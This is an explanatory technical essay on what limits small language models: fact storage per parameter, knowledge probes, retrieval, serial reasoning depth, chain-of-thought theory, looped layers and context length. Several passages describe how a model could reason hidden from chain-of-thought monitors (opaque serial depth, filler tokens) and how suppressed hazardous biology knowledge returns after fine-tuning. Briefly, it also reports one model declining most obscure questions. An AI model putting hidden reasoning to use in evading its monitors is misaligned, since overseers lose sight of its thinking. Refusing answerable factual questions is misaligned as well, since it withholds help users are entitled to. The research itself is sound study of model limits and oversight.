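At 2 bits per parameter, the example model with 4 billion parameters can store 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte. That is enough for about 168 million biographies, not counting the bits needed to store the names. The figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the biography experiments had an eighth as many parameters.

| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | Total | Biographies |
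|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, 16-bit or 8-bit weights | 2 | 8 billion bits | 168 million |
| 100 exposures, 16-bit weights | 1 | 4 billion bits | 84 million |
| 1,000 exposures, weights reduced to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.8 billion bits | 59 million |

The last row matters for budget models because developers often round the weights to 4 bits so that the model fits on a phone. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits after training lost almost none of the stored knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits with the method they used lost more than half.

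A real model will store far fewer than 168 million biographies, because it also needs its weights for grammar, code, other languages and methods of reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters but perhaps not in 4 billion. If the example model trains on 30 trillion tokens, it has room for only one bit per 3,750 tokens, so it must discard nearly everything specific in its training text.

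A mixture of experts can store more for the same computation. In the biography experiments, models with 32 experts used 8.8 percent of their parameters per token but stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary models. At that rate, Qwen4-35B-A3B could hold about 54 billion bits, almost seven times as much as the example model. All 35 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, so it doesn't help a developer whose model must run on a phone. Running the same layers several times, as Huginn does, adds computation but no parameters for storing facts.

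### Testing real models with obscure facts

Bojie Li looked for the same limit in released models, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution or for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer.

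The scores of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size, which accounts for 91 percent of the variation. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points, so a model with 4 billion parameters answers about a third of the questions and one with 40 billion answers about half.

Bojie Li also uses the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The error band is a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so a model that scores like one with 4 billion parameters could have anywhere from 1.3 to 13 billion.

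For mixtures of experts, total parameters account for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 percent. This fits the biography experiments, since a fact can be stored in an expert that most tokens never pass through. However, these percentages overstate the difference. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) re-analyzed the first version of the study and noted that the models' active parameter counts lie close together, which weakens any correlation. It found that the typical error in predicting size was only about 13 percent larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

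The study has one author, who released it in April 2026 without outside review and later acknowledged that software agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days. Sturb and LawrenceC found that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring code did not match the description in the paper. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The revised study drops the disputed scoring rule and 89 faulty questions, and its new estimate is about 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The size estimates for closed models are therefore weak evidence, while the relation between size and score among open models is much stronger.

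Inferring a model's size from its recall requires assuming that nobody could work out the answers from other knowledge, that the models saw similar facts about equally often in training, that they devote similar shares of their weights to such facts, and that they answer when they can. The last assumption often fails, so a low score for factual recall can partly reflect a behavioral limit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 percent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73 percent, but the newer model declined to answer 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier and the older one 15 percent. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored like a model with 18 billion, and Bojie Li suspects that refusals lowered its score too.

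The probes sample how far ordinary pretraining reaches into rare facts before other material uses up the model's capacity, and that depends on the data. Among 78 questions about entities with known Wikipedia traffic, page views correlated with recognition at 0.77. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened, so models often recognize the name but fail to give the date. The probes don't measure how full a model is. At about 9 bits per answer, all 1,400 answers total about 12,600 bits, which a few thousand parameters could hold, so any model in the study could learn the whole test if trained on the answers.

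### Skill per parameter rises while rare facts stay flat

On other tests, small models have improved quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂(S) / N

where N is the model's actual number of parameters, S is its score, and N̂(S) is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need for that score. If the example model matched a reference model with 8 billion parameters, its density would be 2. Among 29 open base models, the highest density at each date followed

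ln ρ_max = A·t + B

with A at about 0.007 per day, so that density doubled every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral four months after Mistral's release. Tsinghua University, in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, later gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for the period from February 2023 to April 2025.

Four of the five benchmarks behind the law test reasoning, mathematics or programming, and only MMLU mainly tests knowledge. Bojie Li checked whether knowledge of rare facts follows the same trend. If it did, scores on the probes should have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month among models of equal size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturb and LawrenceC tested whether this result held in the first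 version of the data when they compared only models from the same developer or family, and when they changed the scoring. The trend stayed close to zero each time.

Among models of equal size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, and scores on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8. Scores on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, rose by 0.03, though only ten models had published scores. These figures help explain how the best MMLU-Pro score for models with 13 billion parameters more than tripled. Much of that gain may have come from better reasoning and better coverage of common academic subjects, without the models storing more rare facts.

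The amount of factual knowledge stored per parameter could not follow the densing law for long. If it started at 2 bits and doubled every 3.5 months, it would fill all 16 bits of every weight within a year. Skills have no such simple bound, because one general method can solve any number of problems.

Sturb and LawrenceC are skeptical of the densing law. They object that Xiao and colleagues calibrated it on tiny in-house models with at most 0.8 billion parameters, and that developers have also been spending more computation on training small models. A rise in density still shows that earlier models were well below the best their architectures could do. The flat line for rare facts doesn't show that models have reached a maximum, since developers may have had little reason to train on obscure founding years.

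### Looking facts up

Longer reasoning does little to recover missing facts. Bojie Li tested 30 pairs of models with and without written reasoning, and reasoning added 2.3 points on average and nothing in the most obscure tier. Some models gained much more, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gained 17 points, so some models hold facts that they don't produce in a direct answer.

With retrieval, a model can use facts that its parameters don't store. A program searches a collection of documents for passages and adds them to the prompt for the model to read.

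*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested this with 250 questions about fusion research. Google's Gemma 4 averaged 34.7 points from memory and about 49 with either of two retrieval systems, mostly because it made fewer serious physics errors. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 gained little from retrieval. Even with retrieval, Gemma 4 finished below the four best models, so retrieval made up for only part of its disadvantage. One retrieval system used 3.4 times as many tokens as the other, with no clear difference in scores.

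Small models may also fail to use what a search finds. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters passages that contained the correct answer. On questions it could not answer from memory, the largest model gave the right answer 14.6 percent of the time, or about 21 percent with more lenient marking. The passages also did harm: it now missed 42 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Since it knew only 18.5 percent of the answers to begin with, the net effect was a gain of about 4 points:

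0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ 4.2

Passages from an ordinary search caused a net loss of 3 points. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference.

These results probably make small models look worse than they are. A passage qualified if it contained the answer's wording, whether or not it answered the question. Pandey searched about 2 percent of English Wikipedia and still found a qualifying passage for 76 percent of the questions, so many passages must have mentioned the right name or date in another context. Ignoring such a passage, or declining to answer from it, was reasonable. The four local models were also older and had weights rounded to 4 bits.

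*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models had never learned a certain subject, but did well on multiple-choice questions about it when the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer. Models of this size can therefore use a relevant passage, at least when they only have to choose among options. Pandey cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on retrieved passages made models much better at using them, which suggests that part of the weakness is learned behavior that training can change.

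Other failures happen when the search misses the answer, before the model reads anything. In Pandey's tests, the best ordinary search placed the answer among its top five passages for only 16 percent of the questions, and for a separate set about obscure subjects it never found an answer. A larger index would help, and the disk space for it is cheap.

Choosing what to search for is harder. A question about when a named museum opened already contains the search terms. But when an engineer asks why a design keeps failing, the answer may lie in a material property that isn't mentioned in the question, and a model that hasn't stored the connection between the two is unlikely to search for that property.

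Some questions also require several searches in sequence. To find where a museum's founder grew up, a model must first search for the founder's name. Pandey included 500 questions that combine several facts, and the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on them than on simple ones. But each of the 500 came with a passage that already contained the final answer, so the results are weak evidence about whether small models can plan a series of searches. Combining facts stored in the weights, without writing out the steps, is a separate difficulty that depends on computation.

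### Writing new facts into the weights

Fine-tuning can also add facts, and the bit counts give a rough idea of the capacity and compute this takes. A million new biographies would take up 48 million bits, or 0.6 percent of the example model's capacity. At about 80 tokens per biography and 1,000 exposures each, the training text comes to 80 billion tokens. Training on it takes about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.3 percent of the compute used for the model's pretraining, though some developers use no more text than this to extend a context window. The estimate assumes that fine-tuning needs as many exposures as pretraining, which may be too pessimistic. A company that wants to add a few thousand facts about its products needs far less compute, but should still write each fact in many different ways.

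Training a model on new facts may erase old ones. Bojie Li cites a study in which models lost memorized facts over successive rounds of fine-tuning. A model near its capacity has to lose something to store more, but a model with spare capacity can also forget, because training changes weights that older facts depend on. With retrieval, a developer can add or correct a document without this risk.

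### Absent and suppressed knowledge

When a model fails to state a fact, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be present but suppressed by later training. O'Brien and colleagues produced both conditions. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed the documents that dealt with one sensitive area of biology, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection. They trained another on the full collection, then applied circuit breaking, a further round of training that scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up. In ordinary tests, both methods sharply reduced knowledge of the subject and left general knowledge almost unchanged.

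The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general encyclopedia text unrelated to the removed subject. The suppressed knowledge soon returned, while the filtered models' scores on the subject didn't change. Since the text taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, the other model must have had that knowledge in its weights all along.

Fine-tuning on the subject itself gave a similar contrast. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier suppression methods had withstood. The training covered the text only twice, compared with 100 or 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments, which may be why the models retained so little of it.

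| Test | Knowledge absent | Knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No change | Returns quickly |
| Fine-tuning on the subject | Returns slowly, if at all | Returns quickly |
| Passage with the answer in the prompt | Model can use it | Model often still fails |

The last row shows that a habit can be harder to get around than a gap in knowledge, contrary to expectation. Supplying the fact was enough for the filtered models, but not for those that also had circuit breaking, because that training interferes with the subject wherever the information comes from. Those models also needed a change to their weights. With both fine-tuning and a passage in the prompt, every model tested could answer.

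The filtered models had the capacity to store the missing subject, since a model with the same architecture learned it from the full collection. They lacked it because their developers left material on it out of the training data. A small model that misses a factual question may likewise have had the capacity to store the answer, but the answer appeared too rarely in its training data for the model to retain it.

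## How much reasoning fits in one forward pass

A model can store two facts and still fail to combine them before it has to answer. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers of one forward pass can perform, the model can't make up for the missing steps by storing more knowledge.

Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but the layers run in order, so only layers 21 and above can use a result that first appears at layer 20. To make that result available to layer 1, the model has to output it as a token, which becomes input to the next pass.

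### Tracking five objects through a series of swaps

Suppose five objects stand in the order ABCDE, and a prompt asks for their order after four swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4. The direct method makes one swap at a time:

ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → ECADB → ECDAB

Each swap starts from the order the previous one produced, so a model with 36 layers that made one swap per layer would run out of layers after 36 swaps.

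A cleverer method combines the swaps before applying them. The first two swaps together move the first object to third place and shift the next two forward one place. The last two exchange the objects at the ends of the row and those in positions 3 and 4. Neither combination depends on the other, so the model could work out both in the same layers and combine the results later. Each round of combining halves the number of items left, so 128 swaps take seven rounds.

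A model that reasons in writing doesn't need this trick, because it can write the new order after each swap and then has only one swap to do in the next step. The 36-layer example model can apply at most 36 layers in sequence if it answers immediately, but up to 4,000 × 36 = 144,000 if it first writes its usual maximum of 4,000 tokens.

The longer chain has a bottleneck after every 36 layers, because the result has to pass through a token. With a vocabulary the size of Qwen3's, one token carries at most about 17 bits. The order of five objects fits in one token, since the 120 possible orders take only about 7 bits. A computation that has to carry forward more than one token can hold must spread its results over multiple tokens.

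### What written steps add in theory

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates through which signals pass in one direction. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, so it counts the steps that must happen in sequence. The most relevant class is TC0, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define in a survey of the field. A problem is in TC0 if a family of circuits, one for each input length n, solves it under these conditions:

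- The depth stays the same however large n becomes.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All but NOT can take any number of inputs.

Such circuits can add, multiply and sort long lists of numbers, so TC0 covers plenty of useful work.

A transformer that answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. To prove this, theorists replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. For an input of n tokens, attention averages up to n numbers, which takes majority gates but only a constant depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. The proof assumes that the model calculates with a number of bits proportional to log n, enough to count tokens and tell positions apart. With a constant number of bits, the circuits don't need majority gates, so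 the limit is tighter.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the computational power a transformer gains by writing intermediate tokens before it answers depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
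| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, and possibly more |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one left-to-right reading. Tracking the five objects is such a problem, with one state for each of the 120 orders. TC0 methods exist for tracking four or fewer objects through a series of any length, but none is known for five, and most theorists believe that none exists. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

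The last two rows of the table follow from a general result about t written steps:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

CoT(t) is the set of problems a transformer can solve with t written steps, and TIME(t) is the set a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in t steps. The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. If t can be any power of n, both sides become P.

The proof of the left-hand side shows how text can serve as memory. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's position. It then attends to the last token written when the head was there and copies the symbol.

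This construction needs a slightly idealized transformer, in which attention uses only the best-matching earlier positions and each layer can normalize a chosen part of its input. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer taking a logarithmic number of steps can solve only problems in a class somewhat larger than TC0, and later work tightened the limit to TC0 itself.

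### What a few more layers add

The theorems above keep the number of layers fixed while the input grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers whose number of layers grows in proportion to log n. These transformers can recognize every regular language and decide whether a path connects two points in a network. If the usual conjectures are true, a fixed-depth transformer that writes out a logarithmic number of steps can do neither, so an extra layer can add more capability than an extra token. Transformers with logarithmic depth probably still can't solve some problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit.

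For regular languages, they showed that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for an input of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their construction uses 33 layers for a series of 128 swaps and at least 37 for a longer one. With suitable weights, the 36-layer example model could therefore follow 128 swaps without writing anything.

A similar construction finds paths through a network of n points with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 36 layers are enough for 512 points. But the method also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, so a context window of 128,000 tokens would limit it to about 50 points.

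Merrill and Sabharwal also checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million series of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest series each model could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. The results fit the line

layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8

so about five extra layers doubled the length. By this formula, 12 layers can follow about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Widening a 6-layer model was much less effective, since each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements.

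Unlike ordinary pretraining, this training graded the model's answer after every rearrangement, so each long example also gave practice at every shorter length.

### How far the theorems apply to real models

The theorems describe inputs that grow without limit, while real prompts are finite. For any fixed input length, some low-depth circuit always solves the problem, even if it is only a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. The theorems also rest on unproved separations between complexity classes. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. If the two are equal, a wide enough transformer might solve every problem in P without writing any steps.

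One lower bound relies on no unproved assumptions, but it doesn't apply at practical prompt lengths. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved that a transformer with L layers fails at a task that requires applying L functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that for the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B, the required number of tokens is itself a number with about 10^34 digits.

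The objection does not apply to the layer count, because a 36-layer model has 36 layers for each token whether or not TC0 equals P, and the formula for following swaps holds for short series as well as long ones. The formula gives a number of layers that is enough, but a cleverer method might need fewer.

The benefit of reasoning in writing also still holds, because anyone can measure it. Kurtulush gave three models the same questions under two conditions. The model either had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, or could reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

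| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B, direct | Qwen-2.5-7B, written | Qwen-2.5-32B, direct | Qwen-2.5-32B, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 23.1 | 91.1 | 39.9 | 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 | 84.3 | 31.9 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.1 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 |

The larger model has 64 layers, more than twice as many as the smaller one. But when it answered directly, it scored less than half as much on GSM8K as the smaller model did with written reasoning. On the knowledge and science tests, where most questions don't need a long chain of steps, written reasoning made little difference. Those scores may partly reflect test questions in the training data. On a set of programming tasks, written reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 74 to 46 percent.

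The theorems don't fully explain the arithmetic scores. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, far fewer than 28 layers, yet the smaller model failed on 77 percent of them. Each step may take several layers, or training may never have produced weights that carry out the steps internally. These models were also trained to write out their steps, so requiring a direct answer kept them from using that method.

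### Measuring the depth of a particular model

Layers are a crude unit because designers can put more or less computation into each one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a finer measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of simple operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token. They want to know how much reasoning a model could do without it being visible to someone monitoring its written reasoning.

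Each operation may combine at most two numbers. Multiplying a number by a weight counts as one, while adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉, since pairs can be added in parallel as in a knockout tournament. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- first hidden layer: multiply (1), apply the activation function (1), total 2
- second hidden layer: multiply (1), add four products (2), apply the activation function (1), total 4
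- output: multiply (1), add four products (2), total 3

The depth is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the same method gives a depth of 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum context length, this is 6,206. These are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, allows a slightly different set of basic operations, so its totals are not comparable with these. It gives an approximate formula for standard transformers:

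depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ tokens⌉ + 17)

The example model has 36 layers, a width of 2,560 and a full window of 128,000 tokens, which give it a depth of 36 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,952. Doubling the layers would double this depth, while doubling the width would increase it by only 5 percent. Writing 4,000 tokens of reasoning does not increase it, because each written token interrupts the hidden chain of computation.

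Opaque serial depth depends on which tokens count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) includes any token whose meaning comes from pretraining on human text, even if later reinforcement learning makes the reasoning hard to follow. The measure therefore depends on the architecture and leaves out most trained habits, so it measures a parametric limit, not how well a model uses its depth. It can also be misleading. Redwood Research attributes the unusually high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to long chains of operations that do very little computation.

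Hidden depth has grown slowly by this measure. Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

### What training discovers

A model may use much less of its depth than the architecture allows. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many reasoning steps models learn to take without writing them down. The puzzle is a star graph, where several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections and gives the point at the end of one branch, and the model has to name the first point on that branch.

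All the branches look alike near the center, so the model has to find the answer by tracing the connections back from the end, which takes more steps on a longer branch. The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and graded only the final answer. They counted a length as solved if the model clearly beat random guessing for at least one of the branch counts tested, which is a lenient standard.

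| Model and training | Steps |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems, in earlier work by Saparov and colleagues | At least 15 |
| Models trained to write out each step | 20, the most tested |

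GPT-4o is vastly larger than the tiny transformer, but it managed only five reasoning steps compared with the tiny transformer's three. Adding layers to the tiny transformer didn't help either. Small transformers reached at least 15 steps when their training included easier problems, so the architecture did not cause the lower limits.

The likely cause is that this kind of training gives no credit for partial progress. On a six-step branch, a model that can trace back three steps does no better than one that guesses. The tiny transformer first learned to name any point next to the center, which amounts to guessing among the branches. It then either found the whole method or memorized the training graphs. When the training data mixes branch lengths, a method that works for short branches earns credit at once, and training can extend it to longer ones.

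Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing. So weights that solve some eight-step problems exist, but training reached them only through easier problems. The researchers also taught the tiny transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed the written steps from its training. It could then solve six-step problems with two branches without writing any steps, twice its previous limit.

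This kind of ceiling doesn't fit neatly into either category. The architecture doesn't set it, because the same architecture does better with other weights. But the ceiling isn't merely behavioral either, because the model has no six-step method for a prompt to bring out. The closest match is Li and Liu's barrier-crossing discovery, because success needs a whole chain of steps that training seldom finds all at once.

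Star graphs may make hidden reasoning look weaker than it is in practice, because real problems often contain clues that make a partial method useful. Costs also limited how much data the researchers could use to fine-tune GPT-4o, and outsiders couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4 at all. Newer models may be able to do more reasoning without writing it out, since Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

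### Combining two facts

A question that combines two stored facts requires two lookups in sequence. To say in a single forward pass when Zinedine's closest friend was born, a model must recall the friend's name and then that person's birthday. If the weights that supply the birthday are in the early layers, the pass may already have passed them by the time the model recalls the name. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites evidence for this account from earlier researchers, who corrected up to 66 percent of a model's wrong answers by copying its internal results from a later layer back into an earlier one.

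In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested the problem with invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. They gave each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy as well as the usual attributes. A small GPT-2 model correctly answered up to 97 percent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 percent of questions that combined two. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored about 1 percent on the combined questions.

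The researchers then added pretraining text that combined facts about some of the people, for instance by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The best mixture raised the score on two-fact questions about those people to 76 percent, even for people who didn't appear in the later fine-tuning. The score stayed at about 1 percent for everyone else. Scores on three-fact questions also stayed at about 1 percent for both groups.

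Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. If a developer adds facts by fine-tuning, the model may therefore recall each new fact but be unable to combine it with others in a single pass. The models were small and the text was artificial, so the near-zero score doesn't apply to large models, because related facts often appear together in their training data.

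Even when the prompt states both facts, pretraining alone may not teach a model to combine them. In a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. One test listed three people's birth years, matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born the same year, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

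Those transformers have 32 layers, and the question takes two lookups. Allen-Zhu summarizes the general lesson as "existence is cheap; learnability is everything." The practical advice is to include simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, because a finished model can be hard to teach. The tests used base models without fine-tuning, so they don't show what later training could fix.

Hidden reasoning also seems to need far more parameters than storing facts does. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on networks of facts governed by rules, such as "a father's father is a grandfather". The models had to choose missing facts that followed from the rules. The size of the smallest model that did as well as any larger one grew in proportion to the complexity of the network, at about 0.008 bits per parameter. Factual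 storage reaches about 2 bits per parameter, or 250 times as much. The comparison is rough because the smaller figure measures uncertainty in searching the network, not the number of facts.

### Adding meaningless tokens

Some models solve problems better without writing out their reasoning if the prompt includes filler between the question and the answer. Brauer and colleagues used filler such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 upwards. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36. Both models gained less on sums that required recalling two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with DeepSeek V3 rising from 21 to 24 percent and Kimi K2 from 27 to 36.

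Filler adds positions at which the model can compute in parallel, but no extra layers in sequence. In theory, a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even with polynomially many filler tokens. Experimental results from Brauer and colleagues are consistent with this. They translated the model's internal results at each layer into the nearest tokens and found the equations' intermediate values spread across the filler dots. The values appeared in the same order of layers as in a pass without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it.

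They also showed that the answer depends on this hidden work. When they replaced the internal results at the dots with those from a different question, the typical rank of that question's answer among the model's possible next tokens rose from 236 to 15.

DeepSeek V3 could therefore score well above 31 percent with just a different prompt, without written reasoning or any change to its weights. A wrapper could add the dots automatically. But a Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters gained only 4 points on one task and nothing on the sums, and earlier researchers found no benefit in older models. The models that gained most have hundreds of billions of parameters, so it is unclear whether a small budget model would gain at all.

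### Running the same layers again

A designer can also add sequential steps without adding parameters by running the same layers several times, as in Huginn. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two models built this way, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Each normally runs its layers four times before producing a token.

Researchers can use looping to separate the effects of size and computation. To test storage, Zhu and colleagues trained small looped and ordinary models on invented biographies. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so running the layers four times didn't let a model store more facts.

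One test of how models use knowledge had them evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, modulo 23, without writing any intermediate steps. The models had to remember the rules of this arithmetic and apply them in the right order.

| Layers | Times run | Correct on the longest expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 92.2% |
| 12 | 1 | 34.8% |

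Two layers run six times beat twelve different layers, with the same computation and far fewer parameters. Repeated layers suit this task because the task applies the same few rules repeatedly. The training budget was fixed, so the twelve-layer model might have caught up if trained longer. Looping can also get around the problem of the friend's birthday, since a name that appears in the late layers of one loop can reach the early layers in the next.

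On most standard benchmarks, the Ouro models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They use less memory but not less computation. Running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about 11 billion operations per token, at two operations per parameter, compared with 8 billion for the example model.

Loops and written steps suit different problems. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) showed that the number of loops a problem needs grows with its longest chain of dependent steps, provided the model is wide enough, while the number of written steps grows with the total number of steps. For example, combining 128 swaps in pairs takes seven loops but 127 written steps. Unlike looping, writing also lets the model estimate some quantities by sampling when an exact count would take too long, because the model draws each token at random.

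A wrapper can't turn an ordinary model into a looped one, because looping feeds internal results back into the layers before the model produces a token. Developers with access to the weights could change the software to repeat some layers, but the weights also have to suit repetition. Zhu and colleagues trained the Ouro models with loops throughout pretraining, on 7.7 trillion tokens, and even these models did worse when run with more loops than in training. On a set of olympiad problems, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 76 percent with its usual four loops and 39 percent with eight.

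## What the context window limits, and how far outside memory helps

Extra layers and written steps don't help with text outside the context window. The example model can take in 128,000 tokens at once, or about 90,000 English words. To work on an archive of 1.28 million tokens, it needs either a window ten times as long or a wrapper that supplies the text in parts.

### What sets the length

Attention compares tokens by their content, so designers have to add information about their order. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains the usual method, rotary position encoding. The model groups the numbers that represent each token into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by

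angle = m · θⱼ

where m is the token's position and θⱼ is the speed at which pair j turns. When the model compares tokens at positions m and n, only the difference (m − n) · θⱼ matters, so a phrase works the same way early and late in a text.

Some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. Suppose one pair turns by a thousandth of a degree per token and every training text has 4,096 tokens. Training then covers angles only up to about 4 degrees, so the weights aren't trained for the 33-degree difference between two tokens 32,768 positions apart.

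*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists two remedies among the advances that made long windows practical. Position Interpolation, from 2023, divides every position by the same factor. Dividing by eight brings the 33 degrees back to 4, but it also squeezes neighboring tokens together, so the model needs some further training. YaRN, which followed soon after, slows the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones nearly unchanged, because the model uses the fast pairs to tell neighboring tokens apart.

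Developers now extend context windows in stages. *Instella* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers extended its window from 4,000 tokens to a target of 128,000 in two training rounds of 20 billion tokens, the second with sequences twice as long as the target. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an extension from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four training steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens each. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that developers usually keep short texts at 70 to 75 percent of the training mixture, which protects performance on short inputs.

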